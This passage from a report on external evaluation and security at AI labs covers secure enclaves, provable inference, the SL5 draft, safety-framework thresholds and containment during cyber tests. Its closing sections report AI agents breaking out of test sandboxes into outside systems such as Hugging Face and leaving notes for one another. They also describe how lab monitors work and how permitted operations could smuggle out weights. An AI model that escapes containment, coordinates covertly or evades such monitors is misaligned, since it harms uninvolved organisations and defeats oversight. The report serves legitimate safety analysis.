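The main remaining danger is that someone misuses the interface itself, for instance through a stolen account. The lab can limit the damage with query caps and short-lived accounts, but if the cap is too low, evaluators will again miss dangerous capabilities that deeper access should help them find.

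### Working on the lab's premises

Some evidence, such as internal test reports, training records and conversations with staff, isn't available through an interface. For this, Charnock and colleagues point to practices from other industries: reading rooms for documents, escorts, background checks, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The evaluator can read documents and ask questions but can't take copies away. The main burden on the lab is staff time.

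Bucknall and colleagues complain that proposals for deeper access concentrate on protecting the developer's property, and that running an evaluator's test on the developer's own servers exposes the test to the developer. An ordinary API has the same weakness, because the lab receives the prompts in plain text.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that a lab's promise not to keep the prompts depends on trust, and that private questions can enter training data by accident. They cite 2024 research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models.

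Leaked questions usually raise a model's score, but in a dangerous-capability test, a lab might prefer a lower score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. An evaluator may also have legal reasons to keep the questions secret, for instance if they contain classified information about weapons.

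### How a secure enclave hides data

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.

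Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the data out, so users need to check what software is running there. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. Users compare the signed fingerprints with the ones they expect, which they can work out if the source code is public and always produces an identical program. They also include a new random number in each attestation request so that nobody can answer it with an old report. They send their data only if everything matches.

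If a lab and an evaluator both make these checks, they can share an enclave. The lab sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the test, and neither can read what the other sent.

The machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would normally have to collude to break the scheme from outside, but a flaw in any layer of the software could also break it, as could someone with tools and physical access to the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious weakness if one of the two parties owns the building that houses the chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges enclaves not secure enough for highly sensitive national-security settings and proposes stronger hardware protection.

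Model size is the other obstacle. According to the workshop report, current enclaves are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The Nvidia H100 chip used in the best-known trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a two-terabyte model would take 25 of them, connected by encrypted links.

Labs have their own reason to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that make encrypted data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, and lists model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt them. If labs build large enclaves to prevent theft of the weights, evaluators could use the same machines.

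### One private evaluation from start to finish

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a mutually private evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours once the model and the data were in the enclave, and that the enclave issued certificates showing it had run only the code both sides had approved. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but no secrets were at stake, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset.

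Trask and colleagues reported a more demanding trial in November 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with private prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests that belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things, and no model had ever processed them. With Google as the lab and AVERI as the evaluator, the procedure works like this:

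1. The lab gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. A standard interface makes this unnecessary.
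5. Both upload the real model, prompts and code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reads the visible code and decides whether to approve the run.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

In Google's trial, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them. This was better than releasing only a score, because evaluators often find broken questions and cheating by rereading transcripts. But Google has to trust the grades unless AVERI shows it the answers.

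The enclave should add less than 5 percent to the computing needed, though Trask and colleagues take that figure from an Nvidia article and don't report a running time for their own trial. The slow part was human work, mainly legal agreements and code review.

The trial protected Google's model better than it protected AVERI's prompts. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or check it against the approved list, because rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Normally, an enclave's users are reassured that the operator and the chip maker are different companies with little reason to collude. Here the operator was the company AVERI was hiding its prompts from. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge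 most of these problems. An independent cloud and an independent verifier would fix some of them.

The uninspected code is a harder problem. Bucknall and colleagues noted in 2025 that an earlier proof of concept let evaluators see a model's architecture, though not its weights. Labs guard their architectures closely, so they want to hide that code, but evaluators have to take any hidden part on trust.

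Lists of approved operations can also fail to prevent leaks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that current AI chips lack protection against attacks that combine individually permitted operations to smuggle data out. For example, a dishonest evaluator's scoring program that is allowed to read, round and report numbers could output a few of the model's weights disguised as scores. A strict limit on the size of the result would keep that loss small.

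Google's trial also differed from a dangerous-capability evaluation because AVERI measured whether the model would answer harmful requests, which is closer to a test of safeguards. To measure the limits of a model's abilities, evaluators would want a helpful-only version, fine-tuning and tools. A hacking test can also run for hours on a simulated network, and the whole setup would have to fit inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues only speculate about secure tests of cyber ability. Their next step is to spread one evaluation over many machines, which testing frontier models requires in any case.

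### Proof of which model gave an answer

An attestation can show which software ran during a test, but not which model the lab serves to customers a month later. For example, after METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, nobody outside Anthropic could check how much the model changed before release.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a possible solution, a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each reply, it supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced that reply. The proof, a zkSNARK, reveals nothing about the weights, and anyone can check it without having them. Unlike an enclave, FlashProve doesn't require trust in a chip maker.

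Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
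| Prove the replies | One H100 handles about 110 tokens a second, at 72 to 94 times the normal cost per chip |
| Send a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, puts the one previous proof for this model at 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster, if the hardware was comparable. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as infeasible for large models. Cryptographic proofs have now run on a much larger model than either enclave trial used, though that model's weights were public.

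FlashProve is still too slow to prove every reply. METR once let a model use up to 32 million tokens on a single attempt, and proving that many would take one chip more than three days. But an evaluator could wait until it has received the replies, then choose a random sample and ask for proofs of those. If the provider used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, a sample of 300 would catch the substitution about 95 percent of the time. If each request has 1,024 tokens, one chip can produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

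This check would help both evaluators and security teams. Evaluators could confirm that the lab serves the model they tested. Security teams could detect whether an intruder or disloyal employee had swapped in a version with a backdoor or altered replies on the way to the user. The provider could not produce valid proofs if the model or its replies had been changed. The workshop report makes the same point and adds that developers therefore have their own incentive to build the technology. They have less incentive to meet most of evaluators' other requests, which cost a lab money and bring it little direct benefit.

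The proof covers only the weights, however, so Fable and Mythos, for example, would have the same fingerprint despite their different filters. If an evaluator tested a helpful-only version, its fingerprint would differ from the public model's by design. Even a little harmless training after the test would change a model's fingerprint, so an evaluator who finds a mismatch knows that something changed but not whether the change matters. The method also doesn't prevent theft, since a thief doesn't need to prove which model they are running.

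Anthropic presents the work as unfinished. According to Pogorelec, the company doesn't promise that the technical paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code all match, and the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in that program shouldn't make a correct checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

People with access to the weights can use checks that need less computation. A lab's security team can rerun a sample of prompts and compare the answers with the recorded ones. However, an unchanged model may still give different answers, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing compact fingerprints of the model's activations instead, and checking those for signs that someone changed the model.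 An outside evaluator without the weights would need the lab, or someone the lab trusts, to do the recomputing.

### What the SL5 standard would let an evaluator do

In March 2026, a nonprofit task force published a first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, of rules for reaching SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale. The rules apply to "covered models", those past a capability threshold that the lab sets for itself, so these are also the models that most need testing. The task force mainly has in mind a lab close to fully automating its own AI research.

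The draft requires all work with a covered model to take place on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated sections of that network, each in a single building. The term does not refer to encrypted chips here, though the draft also requires chips with similar protections.

The draft has no rule for outside evaluators of models. Its general rules would affect them as follows.

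| What the evaluator wants to do | What the draft's general rules imply |
|---|---|
| Send queries | Possible through an API, but only from inside the closed network |
| Fine-tune the model or study its internals | Possible inside a Weight Enclave, using code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature |
| Write and run code interactively | Forbidden inside a Weight Enclave |
| Take out results | Possible within a hardware limit on outgoing data |
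| Bring in test questions | Possible after screening for harmful content |
| Enter the building | Possible with a constant escort, or alone only with the highest clearance and a second cleared person present |

METR could no longer test these models in its usual way, through an API from its own offices. An evaluator's office could in principle join the closed network, but it would have to meet the same building rules, which include shielding against radio signals, a ban on wireless devices and almost no windows. No part of the network is accessible to the public, so independent researchers could no longer make up for missing tests after release.

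The screening rule conflicts with mutually private evaluation. It covers all data from outside, explicitly including evaluation data, and treats attempted jailbreaks as harmful content. Data that fails the screening is quarantined, and people review at least a sample of it. Many evaluators need to submit jailbreaks, so the rule, read literally, would either block their best prompts or show them to the lab's reviewers. A lab could appoint reviewers whom both sides trust, but the draft doesn't discuss this.

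The limit on outgoing data causes a smaller problem for evaluators, who rely on the model's written reasoning to spot cheating and deliberate underperformance. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing that reasoning from the model's answers before they leave the Weight Enclave. Text takes up much less room than weights, so a lab could easily make an exception for evaluators.

Requiring signed code would slow work on a model's internals, which involves a lot of trial and error. If each revision took a day to test and sign, a team with 20 working days could try only about 20 revisions. The lab could instead approve one general tool in advance and let evaluators change its settings, much like the structured interfaces that labs could build today. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the strictest checks on code are feasible for this kind of research.

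The personnel rules may be the most burdensome. Two cleared people have to be present in the protected area at all times. If the evaluators are not cleared, a visit of 20 working days would take at least 40 person-days from the lab's most trusted staff.

The alternative is to clear the evaluators. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, each with its own background checks and obligations. From the third level up, people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fifth they also accept restrictions on their work after they leave. Those terms would suit an evaluator who works with one lab, but they could be a serious obstacle for an organisation that tests the models of four competitors. The draft assigns levels to the staff of outside hardware developers, so a lab could treat evaluators similarly. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't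 US citizens, which could decide whether staff of the UK's AISI may ever enter unescorted.

The task force left this gap even though it had contact with evaluators, including the chief technology officer of Irregular, who was a contributor. It focused on what takes years to prepare, especially buildings and chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Workrooms for evaluators, and chips that can run a mutually private test on a very large model, also take years to prepare. If labs leave them out of the plans now, they may finish highly secure buildings that have nowhere for an outside evaluator to work.

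## How test results set security requirements

A lab that plans a secure building for 2028 has to guess what its models will be able to do by then. For nearer-term decisions, labs have tried to use a rule instead. They name an ability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, test new models for it, and promise stronger protection once a model has it or comes close. They publish these promises in a policy called a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers at least a dozen companies that have one.

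In principle, the rule makes testers useful to security staff, who can cite a test result as a reason to impose costly protections. How well this works in practice depends largely on which results count, how soon protections must follow, and who decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

### What triggers stronger security at three labs

Google ties tests to security most directly. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions, and recommends a security level for each. These security levels follow the goals of RAND's scale but not its lists of measures.

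Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help people with modest resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. This level is RAND's SL2 plus protections, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google recommends the same level for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

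OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A High result in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it said it would revise the framework.

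Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the biggest change as separating what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, some of them about security, and regular reports on the risk from its models. Readers can check more than before, but the new framework ties a particular test result less firmly to a particular level of protection.

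| Company | Results that matter | When protection is due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or a model can stand in for scarce weapons experts | Security goals appear in a roadmap, which Anthropic grades in public | Anthropic, whose trust can request outside review |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | High: before deployment. Critical: during development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
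| Google | A critical capability level | Before further development or deployment | An unnamed "governance function" |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Google gives the least information about who decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google's framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

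The same finding can have very different consequences at different companies. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of a lab's progress. Anthropic sets its threshold at that doubling. Google would probably count it as a substantial acceleration, which calls for SL3. OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so a doubling would fall well short.

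The companies also disagree about how to respond to models' hacking abilities. OpenAI treats a Critical cyber result as a reason to restrict work on a model before release. Google accepts that states may want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but argues that, given automated defence and adaptation by society, security above Level 2+ would hold back innovation too much. That argument works only if defenders get similar models and repair their systems before the thief attacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August 2026 report.

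Google also allows itself to accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment when a rival has weaker safeguards, but requires OpenAI to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Without requirements like OpenAI's, several labs could each justify weak security by pointing to the others.

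### ASL-3 and the exception for insiders

Anthropic reached one of these thresholds under its earlier policy, which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. The security half of ASL-3 covered theft by non-state attackers.

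In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it was planning in October 2024. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and the access would expire. Researchers would get tools that didn't expose the weights directly. Security staff would sweep offices for listening devices and plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it hadn't confirmed this. Reading the uncertain result cautiously allowed Anthropic to add security without first proving that the model was dangerous.

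Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed what the protections had to achieve, in a revision it called minor. Previously, the only insiders the protections did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, including people who could request access to systems that process model weights.

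Critics replied that this could cover a lot of employees. An outsider who hacks an employee's account also gains that employee's access, so a system that is vulnerable to many employees is vulnerable to many outsiders too. The critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time. The timing supports that suspicion but doesn't prove it. Anthropic could reasonably say that stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping a criminal gang, and that it was better to admit this than to promise too much. But RAND's SL3 includes disgruntled employees among the attackers a system should stop, so anyone who took ASL-3 to mean SL3 would have been misled.

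The February 2026 rewrite replaced the text that contained the exception, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now discusses the ASLs in an appendix. The change log records no later amendment about insiders. Google, by contrast, added protection against insiders to its level for misuse risks in April.

A promised protection can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's interpretation of Anthropic's report for a security audience, says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised an earlier judgement of chemical and biological risk as a result. The classifier filtered use of the model rather than protecting its weights, but a security control can fail in the same way.

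### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

AI research itself is a harder case. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions in the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research must plausibly explain the acceleration, rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

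Anthropic estimated in its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in a confidential version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR read the confidential version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

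METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold by then. These two judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the danger is still low.

METR also assessed Anthropic's rate of improvement in October. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

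METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, AI alone brought it to 1.8 times its original level. A strict reader of the policy could conclude that Anthropic was still below the threshold, while a looser reader could conclude that Anthropic had passed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has passed it. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

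METR based this finding on company records and interviews rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Tests had become a poor guide because Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer show gains, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Google also allows itself to use evidence about its own progress for this kind of threshold. It reasons that a thief may try harder than Google to get weapons advice out of a model, but is unlikely to try harder at AI research.

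Company records are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required protection against theft by states. Under the new policy, the finding mostly serves as evidence in an argument about risk. It also came late, since METR published it 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned.

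### How early an upgrade has to start

A result is useful to a security team only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a model's measured ability doubles every *d* months and a security upgrade takes *L* months. To finish before the ability becomes dangerous, the lab has to start when it stands at

1 / 2^(*L*/*d*)

of the dangerous level. If *d* is 4 and *L* is 12, ability will double three times during the upgrade, so the lab has to start at one eighth of the dangerous level. The table gives the starting point for other values.

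| Time the upgrade takes | Ability doubles every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| 12 months | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The calculation assumes that ability grows steadily and can be measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. If a model became dangerous once it could do hacking tasks that take an expert 128 hours, a lab whose security upgrade takes 12 months would have to start upgrading when its model could do 16-hour tasks.

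METR's measurements became unreliable around that point in 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were 16 hours or longer, and that METR considered results in that range unstable. The tasks were not limited to hacking, but the difficulty is common. A lab needs reliable measurements months or years before a model becomes dangerous, and models are improving faster than evaluators can write long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

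If the tests understate ability, the lab has to start even earlier. When a test shows only half of what a model can do, the lab has to start when measured ability reaches one sixteenth of the dangerous level, instead of one eighth. Each factor of two by which the test understates ability shortens the lab's warning by *d* months.

Gaps between tests also delay security upgrades. In October 2024, after finishing one round of testing three days late, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, reasonably wanting to avoid rushed elicitation. With a six-month interval, the worst case is that a model passes the starting point for an upgrade just after a test and the lab finds out six months later. A 12-month upgrade then needs 18 months of warning. If capability doubles every four months, the starting point must be set at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level.

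Labs build in some margin. Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and Google may test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". A year later, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

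Security upgrades take widely varying amounts of time. Anthropic brought ASL-3 into force seven months after describing the planned controls, many of which it already had. If a model's ability doubles every four months, a seven-month upgrade has to start when ability is at about 30 percent of the dangerous level. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 aims for 2028 or 2029, and at that rate ability would grow more than thirtyfold even by 2028. Google allows itself to choose specific protections only after a model has reached a critical level, which adds design work to the delay.

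METR's finding about Anthropic makes this worse. If the pace of progress has doubled, and that carries over to the dangerous ability, then an ability that used to double every four months now doubles every two. A lab that needs 12 months to upgrade its security would have to start when the ability is at one sixty-fourth of the level that requires the upgrade, rather than one eighth. At that point a model may show hardly any sign of the ability, so the lab can't use a test result to decide when to start.

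Labs therefore have to start slow security upgrades based on a forecast, then use test results to correct the forecast. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A lab that had planned its security around that estimate would have been underprepared. If a lab can isolate a network or encrypt weights in a few weeks, it can still wait for a test result before starting.

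### Noisy results, costly findings and early theft

Critics of result-based security can argue that test results are too uncertain for a security team to plan around. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 or 71 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between those estimates amounts to more than ten months of warning.

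Labs have dealt with this by upgrading security when they can't rule a danger out. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. This is sensible because a lab can reverse an unnecessary upgrade but can't undo a theft. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify the upgrade, though. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report Anthropic published on the subject didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

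The person who decides also works for a company that bears the consequences of a positive result, which can delay a release, tie up engineers and slow research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, and says its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause followed a security incident as well as the Astra result, so the test was not the only cause, but a lab that had never run it would have avoided part of the delay.

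A lab can avoid or delay stricter security requirements without cheating, by using weak elicitation, testing late, or defining the threshold so that the next model falls below it. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities was low.

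Anthropic has also redrawn thresholds as its models approached them. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. It says the revision better matches the threat it has in mind, which may well be true, because almost any competent assistant helps significantly with something. But a lab that wanted to avoid the consequences of a result would make the same change and could give the same reason.

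On the other hand, OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, while the model was still in development, and Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. These are good signs, though a company that sells to cyber defenders also benefits from announcing that its model may be exceptionally good at hacking. No public evidence shows a lab avoiding a test to escape a security requirement, but such evidence would be hard to find.

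One remedy is to make strong security the default and let a lab relax it only after showing that a model is below the threshold. The lab would then gain nothing by skipping the test. It would still have a motive to test badly, because a low score would let it relax security, so someone else would have to check the elicitation. Anthropic's trust has had the power to request an outside review of risk reports since April 2026, but had not used that power when the August report came out.

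METR objects that a thief can take a model before anyone has tested it, a problem that better tests can't solve. It points out that society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or build nuclear technology to take strong precautions long before they deploy anything. METR wants labs to secure their weights before developing more powerful models, and to avoid developing models that their protections can't handle.

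The frameworks only partly address this objection. Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, and also runs lighter checks on versions that have finished a round of later training. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, but no one can find that a model has reached it until the weights exist. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it, so storing a model without sufficient protection was a problem even before deployment.

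A new model's own tests therefore come too late to set its first protections, and can only show whether the lab's forecast was good enough. If it wasn't, the lab can tighten security from then on, but the model will already have spent weeks with too little protection.

### What cyber tests tell a lab's defenders

Test results can improve security even when they aren't tied to a threshold. A lab's security staff can use an evaluation of a model's hacking ability to learn what attackers with a similar model can do, and what the lab's own model could do if it attacked the systems around it. A test might show, for example, that a model can find an unknown flaw in well-maintained software and write a working attack. The staff can then look for defences built on the assumption that only a state could do this, and add another barrier there.

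Such results can also show that a rating on RAND's scale is out of date, because the levels are based on what experts thought each class of attacker could do in 2024. If a criminal gang can now get a state's hacking skills from a model, a system rated SL3 may no longer stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, even though the system hasn't changed. A lab with good cyber tests should be among the first to learn this.

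The most detailed public case is OpenAI's. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical result for Astra. It defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its protection and encryption of model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

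OpenAI had already been tightening the security of its systems after an incident in which its technology exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. It also required stronger isolation for model-written code and redesigned its networks so that one compromised program wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet. In response to the Astra result, OpenAI applied the strictest safeguards to work with that model and monitored the model whenever it used tools.

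The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or unauthorised access. If an alert suggests that the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

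OpenAI is also investing in using its models to attack its own security boundaries continuously, and expects models to do most security work soon. This uses the ability that caused the alarm for defence, and could make some upgrades faster, though constructing a building or getting security clearances for staff would still take a long time. The company would also be relying on models whose reliability it is still trying to establish.

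Anthropic has likewise linked its own security to what its models did in tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) responds to cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Its August risk report lists the security of model weights among the measures that can block harmful actions by models the company uses internally.

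Google similarly says that security against theft also protects against a model copying itself out of the lab's systems. It acknowledges that RAND's scale wasn't designed for that case but uses it because it has nothing better. The difference matters in practice because an AI agent that does a researcher's work may have a researcher's permissions, which puts it inside many of the barriers meant for outsiders. Controls against insiders, which Anthropic narrowed in 2025, matter most against such an agent.

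These cases are good evidence that labs change their security in response to test results. They are much weaker evidence that the changes work, because neither company has published a comparison of how well its systems resisted attack before and after the changes.

OpenAI's case is another example of security delaying testing, because evaluators would need a sufficiently secure environment before they could check whether Astra had reached Critical. On 18 August, some of Astra's evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still paused while engineers moved them to safer environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and planned to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for their riskier evaluations.

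## Containing a model while it is tested

OpenAI had to move some of Astra's evaluations to safer environments because a test of hacking ability is itself dangerous. The evaluator gives a model something to attack, working tools and plenty of time, and usually switches off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model to hack. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests.

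Anthropic gives two reasons why cyber evaluations are unusually prone to this. The evaluations favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Repetition helps evaluators find rare abilities, but it also gives rare misconduct more chances to occur. When Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs, it found intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 4 percent in 1,000 runs and almost 99 percent in 100,000. The runs weren't independent, since four of the six intrusions were into the same organisation, but a lab that tests on this scale should still expect to see rare behaviour.

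### Hugging Face: a test, after practice in training

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent (a model working with tools) to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face.

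During training in May, agents whose tasks were blocked started leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some found a way through it to the internet. An internal team saw part of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to agents misusing the service, but OpenAI says the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were leaving notes again the next day.

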